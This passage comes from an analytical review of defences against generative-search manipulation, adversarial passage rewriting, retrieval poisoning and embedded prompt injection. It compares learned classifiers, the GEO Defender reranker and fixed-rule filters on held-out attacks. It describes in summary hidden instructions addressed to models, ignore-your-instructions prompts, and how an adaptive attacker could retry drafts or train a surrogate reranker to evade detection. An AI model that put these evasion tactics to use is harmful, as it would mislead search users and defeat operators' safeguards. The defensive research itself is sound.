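Every manipulated passage in the PRADA training set was altered by PRADA, so the data give no basis for learning to detect manipulation in general rather than PRADA's alterations in particular. A filter tends to learn whichever feature separates the examples most easily, and that is likely to be some mark of the particular method. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning and had already documented it in image recognition and in tests of language understanding.

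A much simplified classifier shows why the easiest feature crowds out the others. Suppose it uses two features of a passage, where $f_1$ measures how many words look like PRADA's typical substitutions and $f_2$ measures how bad the grammar is. It computes the probability of manipulation as

$$p=\sigma(w_1f_1+w_2f_2+b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the error. For the standard loss, the slope for the second weight is

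$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w_2}=(p-y)\,f_2$$

with $y=1$ for an altered passage and $y=0$ for an original. At the start $p$ is about 0.5, so both weights grow. If $f_1$ separates the pairs more cleanly, $w_1$ grows faster and soon brings $p$ to, say, 0.998 for altered passages. The error is then 0.002 instead of 0.5, and the pressure to learn about grammar has fallen to 1/250 of what it was. When a PAT passage arrives, $f_1$ is near zero and $w_2$ is still small, so the passage goes through even if its grammar is terrible.

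Something like this may have happened in the 2023 experiment. Bad grammar was a detectable weakness in both PRADA and PAT passages. A grammar checker that had never trained on attacks flagged 83.2% of PRADA passages and 82.1% of PAT passages at the same threshold, along with about a fifth of the originals. A RoBERTa classifier trained on PRADA could in principle have learned to detect bad grammar and then caught many PAT passages. It caught 0.39% of them, so it had presumably found an easier way to identify PRADA. This explanation is an inference from the scores, because Chen and colleagues did not examine which features their classifiers used.

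The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa also fits this view. RoBERTa did better on all three known attacks when neither classifier was given the query, but it caught fewer passages than BERT in five of the six held-out tests. BERT may have caught more partly because it flags more passages of any kind, since it also flagged more of the unmanipulated originals, whichever attack it had trained on.

### Newer classifiers and more attacks

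BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and a limited search found no rerun of the 2023 matrix with current models or more attack families. The closest work is *GEO-Flag*, in which Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) built 3,200 pages around 400 queries about health, finance, technology and travel. They fine-tuned two newer models to detect GEO, ModernBERT (an updated relative of BERT) and Qwen3-0.6B (a small language model). Their eight attack families include learned rewriting rules, embedded instructions, and rewriting by hand. They kept the test queries out of training, but every family appears in both training and test, so none of their scores measures detection of a family the models were not trained on.

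Modern rewriting methods leave marks that a classifier can learn to tell apart. Chu and colleagues trained ModernBERT to identify which of six groups of methods, if any, had produced a page. It was right 83.0% of the time, while always answering "none" would have scored about 37%. A filter could therefore learn each modern method separately instead of learning what the methods have in common, as it could with the attacks of 2023.

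Classifiers can also learn a feature unrelated to manipulation. Language models wrote most of the manipulated pages, and some detectors seem to have responded partly to AI-written text. The detector with the best overall score used the frequencies of words and word pairs. Its false positive rate on honest AI-written pages differed by 55.8 percentage points from its rate on honest human-written pages. For ModernBERT, the difference was 26.3 points. Chu and colleagues say that such differences are consistent with a shortcut but don't establish what rule a detector follows.

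Training on a family of attacks did not guarantee detection either. ModernBERT caught all 48 test pages from a method that has a language model revise its own rewrite, but only 24 of the 54 pages that people had rewritten by hand. It caught 9 of the 26 pages from the lightest setting of AutoGEO, which leaves at least 80% of the words in place. These subsets are small, but the large differences suggest that detection depends a good deal on how much of a page changes and whether a person or a language model changes it. A filter's overall score on known families could therefore mislead an operator even before a new family appears.

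Chu and colleagues also tried to remove the authorship shortcut. Their method, intervention-paired training, requires the classifier's score for a page to rise by a set margin after a GEO rewrite and to stay about the same after a language model merely corrects the page's grammar and phrasing. Chen and colleagues' training data also paired originals with altered texts, but it contained no such harmless edits, so every edited text in it was an attack. With intervention-paired training, ModernBERT's F1 score rose from 0.862 to 0.944, and the difference in false positive rates fell from 26.3 to 10.8 points.

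This is a useful objection to the pessimistic view because it shows that training can weaken a shortcut. But the designers had to identify the shortcut before they could build examples to counter it. It is unknown whether the improved classifier would also do better on a new family of attacks, and Chu and colleagues warn that their results don't guarantee it.

### Larger models and malicious prompts

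Fomin ran a broader test with larger models, but on malicious prompts instead of web pages. The test used about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in material such as emails. Fomin ran each prompt through an existing language model, without retraining it, and used a simple linear classifier on the model's internal activations to decide whether the prompt was malicious. For Llama-3.1-8B, the main model, these activations were 4,096 numbers taken at the end of the user's message.

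Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation with the leave-one-dataset-out tests described earlier, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC requires no threshold, so the doubt about the 0.5 cut-off in the 2023 experiment does not apply here.

| Model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
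| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gap between cross-validation and held-out results is about 8 to 17 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier put a malicious and a harmless prompt in the wrong order 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time on held-out datasets. Fomin also tested Llama-3.3-70B on held-out datasets, without a matching cross-validation run, and the error rate was 9.0% (an AUC of 0.910), so a model almost nine times as large did no better. This weakens the objection that the 2023 classifiers failed because they were small, although a linear classifier on fixed activations may not make full use of a larger model.

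Still, an AUC of 0.91 is far better than the near-total failure in the 2023 matrix. The most likely reason is that Fomin trained each classifier on 16 other datasets, several of which often resembled the one held out. The results support a weaker view, that learned filters lose much but not all of their accuracy on unfamiliar data.

The loss also varied widely between datasets. Accuracy on one collection of injected instructions fell from 97.9% to 96.7% when Fomin held it out of training, while accuracy on another fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Accuracy on harmless emails from the energy company Enron fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the classifier wrongly flagged about one email in six. Part of the overall gap therefore comes from false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text rather than missed attacks.

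To look for shortcuts directly, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at a time and each ideally stands for one concept. For each feature $j$, Fomin compared its weight in the full classifier, $w_j$, with its weight after removing dataset $i$ from training:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

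If a feature's weight is 2.0 in the full classifier but only 0.06 when one dataset is removed, its retention is 3%, and its apparent value came almost entirely from that dataset. Fomin found a feature with 3% retention that was active far more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so it would have passed a simple check.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 50%, and found 14 shortcuts among the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 for Gemma-3-27B (44%). The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 30% to 70%. In a separate test, a classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the information needed for such shortcuts was readily available.

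However, removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The remaining features seem to carry much of the same information. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points for random directions. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify malice. Seven standard corrections also failed to close the gap, including one that penalised the classifier during training for retaining information about the source dataset. The evidence for shortcuts is good, but an operator probably can't fix a filter by deleting a handful of bad features.

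### From embedded instructions to fluent pages

Three of Fomin's datasets are the most relevant to search. They contain indirect attacks, in which the attacker hides an instruction in an email, a table or a tool's output that a language model will read. The camera seller's white-on-white instruction is an attack of this type. When tested on each dataset after training without it, the Llama-3.1-8B classifier was right on 98.9% of one, 71.4% of another and 63.1% of the third. Results varied greatly with the layer and model used. Using activations from an earlier layer reduced the 63.1% to 14.2%, and the classifier based on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the attacks in the dataset where the Llama classifier scored 98.9%.

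Even so, the held-out classifier detected more indirect attacks than LlamaGuard, Meta's ready-made filter for unsafe conversations. At a strict threshold, the classifier detected 53.1% of these attacks and flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, while LlamaGuard detected 27.4% and flagged 3.0%. LlamaGuard is a weak baseline because Meta did not design it mainly for such attacks, but the result shows that a learned filter can be of some use on a dataset it was not trained on.

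Removing all three indirect datasets from training at once lowered average accuracy on them only slightly further, from 62.3% to 61.6%. On one of them, accuracy rose by 9.9 points. If learned filters recognised only the type of attack in their training data, accuracy should have fallen sharply. However, the remaining data included prompts that directly tell a model to ignore its instructions, and the classifier may have carried over what it learned from those.

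That kind of carry-over seems less likely for fluent page manipulation. An embedded instruction has to address the model, so different attacks share an element that a filter could learn. A similar shared element may explain why *PP3D* did so well on new scam campaigns, since a page that tricks visitors into installing software has to show them something to click. A fluent rewrite of the camera page needs no such element, because it can rely on statistics, quotations and a confident tone, which good pages also have.

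There is also reason to expect a smaller gap for web pages. Fomin's datasets range from office emails to computer code, so they differ in format far more than ten web pages about cameras do, and those differences probably account for part of the gap. Fomin's figures therefore can't be used as a lower or upper bound on the transfer gap for fluent rewriting.

Chu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they tested the same detectors on both kinds of attack. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was given only a description of the task, flagged all 24 pages that had instructions added around otherwise unchanged text, but only 2 of the 54 hand-rewritten pages and 4 of the 26 from the lightest AutoGEO setting. ModernBERT caught only 5 of the 24 pages with instructions, but 64 of 66 from a method that rewrites the whole page to suit several kinds of reader. A detector's success on embedded instructions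 is thus a poor guide to its success on fluent rewriting. ModernBERT may have missed most of the pages with instructions partly because only 26 of the roughly 1,400 manipulated pages in its training data were of the instruction-only kind, and it could fit most of the others by learning to recognise heavy rewriting.

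## The view that a learned defence can pick up what attacks share

To appear in a generative search engine's answer, a page needs features that lead the engine's models to select it as a source, such as statistics, citations and an authoritative tone. Many manipulation methods may therefore add similar features, even if they were designed separately. If so, a defence trained on several methods could learn what they have in common and recognise it in a new one.

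The main evidence for this view is GEO Defender, a defence that Li and colleagues built from 36 attack instances and tested on four attack methods it was not trained on. The pages these attacks rewrite keep their facts and contain no commands to the model. Li and colleagues conclude that a defence has to learn the engine's preferences and how rewriting exploits them.

### Training the reranker on comparisons

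GEO Defender's reranker is based on Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, a small open model for judging whether a page meets a query. The page's score $s$ is the model's raw score for the answer "yes" minus its raw score for "no". The trained add-on is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model.

Each training example has three pages: an original honest page $d^+$, its rewrite $d^a$, and another honest page $d^b$ for the same query. The scores are first converted into probabilities, which add up to 1 over the pages in the list:

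$$\pi(d)=\frac{e^{s(d)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{s(d')}}$$

The residual is the logarithm of a page's new probability divided by its old one, where $\pi_0$ comes from the frozen model and $\pi_\theta$ from the model with its adapter:

$$r(d)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(d)}{\pi_0(d)}$$

A positive residual means that the adapter has promoted the page, and a negative one that it has demoted it. For a preferred page $w$ and a less preferred page $l$, the preference loss is

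$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(w,l)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(w)-r(l)\,]\big),\qquad \beta=0.10$$

The two pages share a denominator, which cancels, so $r(w)-r(l)$ reduces to the improvement in the preferred page's lead described earlier. The full loss combines the two preferences with a consistency term:

$$\mathcal L=1.10\,\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(d^+,d^a)+0.90\,\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(d^b,d^a)+0.15\,\big(r(d^+)-r(d^b)\big)^2$$

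The table below shows one training step for the camera query, with invented scores.

| Page | Old score | Old probability | New score | New probability | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original camera page | 2.00 | 23.1% | 2.55 | 47.0% | +0.71 |
| Its rewrite | 3.00 | 62.9% | 2.00 | 27.1% | −0.84 |
| Another honest page | 1.50 | 14.0% | 1.95 | 25.8% | +0.61 |

Before the step, all the residuals are zero and the loss is 1.386. The slope of the loss has a size of 0.100 for the rewrite's score, 0.055 for the original's and 0.045 for the other honest page's. The step moves each score by ten times its slope, lowering the rewrite's score and raising the other two. The original's lead over the rewrite improves by 1.55 and the other honest page's by 1.45, and the loss falls to 1.243. Real training changes the adapter's weights, not the scores directly, so each step affects every page the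 model might read.

After this step, the rewrite is still slightly ahead of the other honest page. Training continues to push in the same direction because the loss depends on how much a lead has improved, not on which page is ahead. The push weakens slowly because $\beta$ is small. It keeps about 92% of its strength after this step, and would fall to half only once a lead had improved by about 11 points. In the simplified classifier described earlier, the push to learn other features nearly vanished once one easy feature separated the examples. The push weakens more slowly in GEO Defender, which may leave more opportunity to learn several features, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

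Training on three methods at once probably matters more. It favours features that all three methods add, because these help with every comparison, while a quirk of one method helps with only a third. Training did not favour shared features in this way for the 2023 classifiers trained on a single attack.

The consistency term prevents a different shortcut. Suppose the adapter raised the original camera page's score by 3 and left the scores of its rewrite and the other honest page unchanged. The original would overtake its rewrite, but the two honest pages' residuals would differ by 3. That difference would add 1.35 to the loss, almost as much as the entire loss at the start.

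### Learning written guidance

GEO Defender's second stage is the library of written rules for the answering model. Some rules cover what to distrust, some cover what to protect, and others help keep enough evidence to answer the question. Each rule lists signals that call for caution, signals in a page's favour, and when to apply the rule. The model can then use a page normally, keep it only as a fallback, or exclude it. A rule for the camera query might call for caution about precise test results with no traceable source, but exempt pages that explain how they tested the cameras.

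The library starts empty. Li and colleagues set up six cases that contrast a correct rejection of an attack page with wrongful rejections of honest pages and with a model that accepts everything. A rule-writing model called the Analyzer compares these outcomes and drafts at most ten initial rules. The answering model then works through the other 30 training cases in three batches of ten. In most set-ups it also reports which pages it trusted, which rules it used and why.

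The attack labels are used only after the answers are complete, to sort them into successes and failures. The Analyzer then proposes rules to add, refine, merge or remove, and a simple program checks that the changes are valid.

The Analyzer's instructions favour general rules by telling it to improve the boundaries of existing rules instead of adding many narrow ones. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they also forbid rules that depend on the name of an attack method, a page's rank or the exact subject of a query. A classifier trained in the usual way has no comparable instruction to ignore features that happen to work.

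The guidance is learned, since different attack examples would have produced different rules, but once finished it works like a fixed rubric that an operator can edit or give to another model.

The Analyzer's pretraining data may also have included text about GEO. After studying three methods, it could write rules that draw on knowledge of other methods, including the original GEO method from 2024. This could help in practice, but it makes the test of unseen methods less strict. The first update, based on just six cases, brought the largest improvement for all five answering models. Either the useful lessons are simple, or much of what the Analyzer wrote came from its pretraining.

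A general warning does not seem to be enough by itself. Li and colleagues also tried a short, fixed instruction to be wary of wording designed to influence the choice of sources, which reduced average ASR only from 50.32% to 46.98%. But the learned library is also more detailed than this instruction, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the attack examples from the effect of the added detail.

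### Results on five models

The full system cut ASR to below 8% for every answering model. The last two columns of the table show how many times honest pages were cited, as a percentage of the count when all ten candidate pages were honest.

| Answering model | ASR, no defence | ASR, GEO Defender | Honest citations, no defence | Honest citations, GEO Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.45% | 5.03% | 89.66% | 86.68% |
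| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.92% | 5.52% | 88.75% | 105.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.35% | 5.19% | 86.16% | 87.19% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.76% | 7.47% | 86.46% | 87.64% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.14% | 7.79% | 87.96% | 103.84% |
| Average | 50.32% | 6.20% | 87.80% | 94.12% |

Claude and GLM cited more honest pages than they did with no attack present, while the other three models stayed close to their undefended levels, so the average of 94.12% for honest citations is not typical of any model. The measure only counts citations, so it doesn't show whether they are the most useful ones.

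Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate how much the manipulated page influenced each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from 35.95 to 3.89, proportionally about as much as ASR did. In a separate comparison with answers from the honest page lists, the defended answers scored 0.01 lower on average, on a scale from −2 to 2. Only GPT-5.5's own answers clearly declined, by 0.12. The defence therefore doesn't seem to work by making answers much worse.

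Li and colleagues tested the two stages separately on GPT-5.5.

| Defence | ASR | Honest citations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.45% | 89.66% |
| Reranker only | 10.06% | 98.79% |
| Written guidance only | 10.39% | 77.99% |
| Both | 5.03% | 86.68% |

Each stage is effective alone, so the result does not depend on one learned component. Out of 616 attacks, 280 succeeded without a defence, 64 with the guidance alone and 62 with the reranker alone. But the two stages overlap in which attacks they stop. If the guidance had stopped the same share of the reranker's 62 failures as it did of the 280 attacks that succeeded without a defence, about 14 would have succeeded against both stages together, but 31 did.

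One explanation is that an attack that evades the reranker also tends to evade the guidance, which is plausible because both come from the same 36 training cases. Another is that some of the remaining pages are so relevant that the model would have cited them in any form. Either way, an operator shouldn't treat the two stages as independent protection against a new attack.

The guidance also transfers between answering models. When Li and colleagues gave each model's library to the others, ASR stayed between 4.06% and 9.09%. DeepSeek's library had the lowest average ASR, 5.58% across the five models, compared with 6.20% when each model used its own. The ban on rules tied to particular methods or subjects may have helped, but we can't attribute the difference to it because DeepSeek's library also came from the model's reasoning text instead of a structured report.

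All of these tests included the reranker, which accounts for much of the low ASR. With GPT-5.5, the reranker alone left 62 successful attacks, and adding GPT-5.5's own library reduced this to 31. Libraries from the other four models reduced it to between 37 and 49, so they provided roughly 40% to 80% of the benefit of GPT-5.5's own. This is good evidence that the guidance isn't specific to one answering model, but the tests all used the same attacks, so they don't show that it works on new kinds of attack.

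### Performance on the unseen methods

The three methods used in training all automate the search for a better rewrite of a page. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) offers the first, AutoGEO, to content providers who want more visibility. AutoGEO learns what an engine prefers in the pages it uses, then rewrites other pages to match. AgenticGEO uses an agent that improves its own rewriting strategies, and in MAGEO, several agents build up reusable strategies.

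The four unseen methods use different techniques to make a page more visible. The original GEO method applies handwritten strategies, such as adding citations and statistics. RAID-GSEO infers what different kinds of reader might want and rewrites the page to suit them. GEO-SFE changes the page's structure, and IF-GEO optimises one page for several queries at once.

Li and colleagues report that GEO Defender did about as well against the original GEO method and RAID-GSEO as against the three methods used in training. Results for GEO-SFE and IF-GEO varied more, though the defence still gave substantial protection against both. The results may have varied because changes to a page's structure and compromises between queries look less like the training attacks than added statistics do, but Li and colleagues don't establish the cause.

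They show the results for individual methods on a chart without giving the exact values. The overall averages do limit how badly the defence could have done. An ASR of 6.20% over 616 attacks is an average of 38.2 successful attacks per answering model. If every one of them used an unseen method, the ASR for the 352 unseen-method attacks would be

$$\frac{38.2}{352}\approx 10.9\%$$

That would still be far below the undefended average of about 50%, so it would be strong evidence of transfer unless the unseen methods were much weaker than the others to begin with. A difference in strength probably doesn't explain the result, because protection is also broadly similar for seen and unseen methods after adjusting for each method's undefended influence.

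The limit for a single method is much looser. Each method accounts for 88 attacks, so if all the successes came from one method, its ASR would be

$$\frac{38.2}{88}\approx 43.4\%$$

Against GLM-5.2, 48 attacks succeeded, and the corresponding figure is 54.5%, slightly above the model's undefended average for all methods. The overall average is therefore consistent with the defence failing completely on one method. The chart rules out such an extreme failure, since Li and colleagues describe substantial protection against all four unseen methods.

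A moderate weakness is more plausible. If the ASR were 4% for each of the three seen methods, for the original GEO method and for RAID-GSEO, it would have to average 11.7% for GEO-SFE and IF-GEO to produce the same overall result. An attacker who discovered this could nearly triple the chance of success by switching methods. These numbers are illustrative, but the possibility of such a gap is why an operator would want the exact figures for each method.

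Chance may account for some of the variation. With 88 queries and an attack success rate of about 6%, the margin of error for one method and one answering model is roughly 5 percentage points either way. Testing five answering models reduces this error less than testing five times as many queries would, because all five models received the same rewritten pages.

The larger limitation is that all seven methods produce fluent rewrites, so the result is little evidence of how the reranker would handle hidden instructions or appended reviews. The training comparisons also include no harmless rewrites, so the reranker may have learned to demote rewritten text in general.

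Li and colleagues do not report a test with an adaptive attacker. Their attacks were written without feedback from GEO Defender, but a real seller could publish a draft, check whether the engine cites it, and try again. If each draft had an independent 6.2% chance of success, 20 drafts would give the seller a 72% chance of at least one citation. Drafts of the same page tend to succeed or fail together, so the real chance would be lower, though a seller who learned from each failure could raise it. GEO Defender's method is also public, so an attacker could train a similar reranker and use it to choose the best draft before publishing.

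### Other learned defences

Comparable tests of other learned defences for search seem rare. The method most similar to GEO Defender's reranker is the paired training of Chu and colleagues, described earlier, which adds the harmless edits that Li and colleagues' comparisons lack. Chu and colleagues wanted the detector to recognise even small changes made by optimisation, whatever the method.

A simpler way to stop the detector from relying on who wrote the page is to penalise it for retaining information about authorship. This raised ModernBERT's F1 score to 0.897, compared with 0.944 with paired training. Showing the detector what optimisation changes in a page therefore seems to help more than suppressing one known shortcut.

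A second test used 281 new queries, each with an honest page and an optimised one. The detector trained on pairs flagged 89.0% of the optimised pages and about 1% of the honest ones. But Chu and colleagues made the new pages with the same procedure as before, so the test covers new queries and source pages but no new methods. They present paired training as a practical way to update a detector with examples of new methods, which suggests they expect detectors to need updating.

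Paired training also doesn't guarantee that a detector learns only what the methods share, because a model trained this way can still learn the marks of each method. When Chu and colleagues used it to train ModernBERT to name the group of methods behind a page, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 90.6%, and recall for pages rewritten by hand rose from 33.3% to 75.9%. That model was trained to tell the methods apart, so the result doesn't show what the ordinary detector uses.

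Even if a learned defence has picked up something general, its detection threshold limits what it can catch. C-GEO Guard, the vector-based defence from Zheng and colleagues, flags a text when its vector is similar enough to the centre of a known class of attack. Its model card, *c geo guard*, gives two thresholds for this similarity, on a scale where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The main experiments use 0.90, chosen to keep false positives low. The alternative, 0.84, catches more attacks and gave the best F1 score on the calibration data.

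The stricter threshold, 0.90, blocks vectors within about 26 degrees of a known centre, and the looser one, 0.84, blocks those within about 33 degrees. An unfamiliar attack whose vector is 30 degrees away would get through at 0.90 but be blocked at 0.84. The operator has to choose a threshold without knowing where the next attack will lie, and a looser one will probably block more honest pages too.

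Related defences protect retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from retrieved documents, against poisoning (planting documents that contain false information). *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes two filters, FilterRAG and ML-FilterRAG. FilterRAG flags texts in which the concentration of words related to the query and answer exceeds a single threshold. Both filters removed many planted texts on three collections of questions. But all the attacks were versions of one method, PoisonedRAG, with and without access to the internals of the system under attack, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of poisoning.

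Other defences train the answering model itself, which GEO Defender avoids. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, covers several of these methods. One, RAAT, sorts realistic retrieval errors into types and trains the model on all of them. Another, RbFT, trains the model to spot defective documents and still extract what is useful from them. Like GEO Defender, these methods rely on varied training examples to teach something that applies beyond those examples. But an operator who uses a commercial model through its provider often can't retrain it, and one who can would have to repeat the training each time the model changed.

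*RAGuard* (2026) is designed to reduce the risk of relying on known attacks. Its first layer is a retriever trained on synthetic poisoned documents, and the paper warns that such retrievers may overfit to the kinds of poison in their training data. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, training the retriever still left an attack success rate of 7.2% when 10% of the documents were poisoned.

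RAGuard's second layer needs no labelled attacks. It removes each retrieved document in turn and measures how much the answer and the model's uncertainty change. This layer eliminated the remaining successful attacks, even without the trained retriever. The retriever still helped by improving the ranking of documents, but RAGuard relies on the second layer to handle unseen attacks that get past the retriever.

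## The view that fixed rules carry over better

A fixed-rule defence is not trained on attacks, so it cannot learn features specific to any one of them. A rule that works on known attacks should therefore have a reasonable chance of working on new ones.

Zhou, Pei and Tang made an early case for fixed rules in *A Spamicity Approach to Web Spam Detection* (2008). They pointed out that spammers keep inventing tricks, so a trained filter constantly needs new examples. They also doubted that people could label those examples reliably, since a spam page differs from a popular one mainly in whether it deserves its popularity. They proposed measuring something that spammers have to do to succeed. For instance, a spammer with few supporting pages has to link them very efficiently to rank highly, and any disguise that makes the links less efficient also lowers the rank.

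The argument is much stronger when a rule measures a property that an attack needs in order to succeed, because switching to a new method then doesn't help the attacker. If the property is only a side effect of the methods known so far, a better method may lack it.

### Three signals

The first of Chen and colleagues' three fixed signals is perplexity, which they computed with GPT-2 over the whole passage. A perplexity of 44 means the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a random choice among 44 equally likely tokens. Swapped words and trigger words tend to raise perplexity.

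Term spamicity compares a page's word counts with the most extreme counts possible. Zhou and Pei (2009), in *OSD*, describe a browser tool that computes it as

$$\text{spamicity}(p)=\frac{\mathrm{TFIDF}(p)}{\mathrm{TFIDF}_{\max}(p)},\qquad \mathrm{TFIDF}(p)=\sum_{t\in p}\mathrm{TF}(t)\times\mathrm{IDF}(t)$$

where $\mathrm{TF}(t)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs on the page, and $\mathrm{IDF}(t)$ is the number of pages in the collection divided by the number that contain $t$, so rare words count for more. The denominator is the highest score that a page could reach with the same number of different keywords and the same number of occurrences in total.

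Suppose, to simplify, that a camera page uses three keywords, with IDF values of 2, 5 and 10, a total of ten times. An honest page might use them four, four and two times, for a score of 48. The maximum score is 87, from using the two more common words once each and the rarest eight times. The honest page's spamicity is therefore 48/87, or 0.55. A stuffed page that uses the words one, two and seven times scores 82, for a spamicity of 0.94. Zhou and Pei regard a page as probable spam when this ratio is close to 1.

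The third signal is grammatical acceptability. Chen and colleagues used an existing RoBERTa model trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or not. The model gives the probability that a passage is acceptable, and the filter discards passages whose probability falls below a threshold. The model did learn from examples, but none were attacks on search engines.

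### How well the signals carried over

The table shows accuracy in per cent when Chen and colleagues tuned each threshold on the training passages for one attack, marked in bold. As before, a useless filter scores 50%.

| Threshold tuned on | Signal | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Grammar | **81.1** | 80.5 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| PRADA | Perplexity | **76.0** | 57.7 | 50.4 | 16.8 |
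| PRADA | Spamicity | **50.0** | 50.4 | 51.6 | 0.7 |
| PAT | Grammar | 81.2 | **80.6** | 58.4 | 23.2 |
| PAT | Perplexity | 72.0 | **59.9** | 51.4 | 38.1 |
| PAT | Spamicity | 48.1 | **59.0** | 69.8 | 38.6 |
| IDEM | Grammar | 77.6 | 77.2 | **59.2** | 39.6 |
| IDEM | Perplexity | 66.1 | 58.6 | **52.1** | 57.5 |
| IDEM | Spamicity | 48.9 | 58.3 | **69.8** | 28.5 |

The grammar filter tuned on PRADA scored 80.5% on PAT and 58.1% on IDEM. RoBERTa trained on PRADA, without the query, scored 50.1% and 49.9%. Averaged over all three choices of tuning attack, the grammar filter's accuracy was 73.6% on the attack it was tuned on and 72.2% on the others, a gap of 1.5 points. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 51.7%, a gap of about 47 points.

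This supports the view, but the gap is small because only one number, the threshold, was set using the attack data, which left the filter little to overfit. The grammar filter did poorly on IDEM because IDEM's inserted sentences are mostly grammatical, so no threshold on a grammar score can reliably separate them from ordinary text. Even tuning on IDEM itself raised accuracy only to 59.2%, so the weak result isn't a failure to transfer. An operator with a fixed rule therefore has less reason to worry about whether an attack is new than about whether it has the feature the rule measures.

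Spamicity shows that a mark spammers once had to leave can become avoidable when ranking methods change. When engines ranked pages largely by word counts, a spammer had to push those counts up. Neural rankers respond to meaning, so PRADA can raise a passage's rank by replacing words, and spamicity did not detect it at any threshold. The best thresholds for PAT and IDEM were 0.14 and 0.16, far below the values close to 1 that Zhou and Pei had in mind. Spamicity still did better than the other two signals on IDEM, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the query words that IDEM adds.

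Combining the grammar and spamicity filters might cover all three attacks, since one works on PRADA and PAT and the other on IDEM, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. With thresholds tuned on all three attacks, the grammar filter wrongly flagged 26.2% of original passages and the spamicity filter 28.5%. If these errors were independent, the two filters together would wrongly flag about 47%.

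### What filtering did to the rankings

Accuracy on balanced test sets says little about whether a filter improves search. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second test on ranked lists. For each query, they took the top 1,000 passages from a keyword search, replaced up to three with manipulated versions, let a filter discard whatever it flagged, and had the neural ranker order the rest. They measured the result with MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank:

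$$\mathrm{MRR@10}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the position of the first relevant passage for query $i$, and the term counts as zero if no relevant passage is in the top ten. A search engine that always put the first relevant passage in second place would score 0.5.

| Filter | Attacks flagged | Relevant passages lost per query | MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | – | – | 0.392 |
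| Attack, no filter | – | – | 0.360 |
| Grammar | 72.4% | 0.26 | 0.304 |
| Perplexity | 49.3% | 0.31 | 0.273 |
| Spamicity | 46.9% | 0.74 | 0.122 |
| RoBERTa, no query | 97.7% | 0.02 | 0.384 |

The attacks lowered MRR@10 by 0.032. The grammar filter, the best of the three fixed signals, lowered it by a further 0.056, which is more than the attacks did.

Most of the damage came from discarding relevant passages. If the grammar filter removed the only relevant passage for 26% of queries and changed nothing else, MRR@10 would fall to about 0.266. The actual figure is higher because the filter also discarded passages ranked above the relevant one, an average of 2.6 per query. But about 2.4 of these were not attacks, so catching attacks contributed little to this partial recovery.

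Spamicity was especially harmful because it tended to flag relevant passages. It flagged about 30% of the original passages in these lists, yet discarded 0.74 relevant ones per query. This may be because a passage about one subject naturally repeats the words for it.

A more cautious threshold did not make any of the three signals effective. When Chen and colleagues searched for the thresholds that gave the best rankings, the resulting filters were nearly inactive, catching between 0% and 1.2% of the attacks and leaving MRR@10 at about 0.36.

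The comparison with RoBERTa has limited relevance to new attacks because Chen and colleagues ran the ranking test only with filters tuned or trained on all three attacks. RoBERTa scored 0.384 after training on every attack in the test. Versions trained on a single attack caught few of the other attacks but flagged at most 2.6% of originals, so against a new attack they would probably have left the ranking score close to 0.36. An operator facing a new attack may have done better with a trained filter that missed most of it than with a grammar filter that works but discards a quarter of honest passages.

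### When the signal points the wrong way

The 2023 attacks made text somewhat worse, so perplexity and grammar checks could pick up a difference. Fluent rewriting often makes text more predictable, which lowers its perplexity. On GEO-DefenseBench, Li and colleagues' perplexity filter flagged 2.4% of attack pages (15 of 616) and 4.5% of honest ones (252 of 5,544).

The filter moves flagged pages below all the others before the top five go to the language model. This kept eight attack pages out of the top five, but the filter also demoted some legitimate pages, which let in four attack pages that had ranked below them. The number of attack pages that reached the model fell from 345 to 341. The average attack success rate fell only from 50.32% to 50.03%, and it rose slightly for two of the five answering models.

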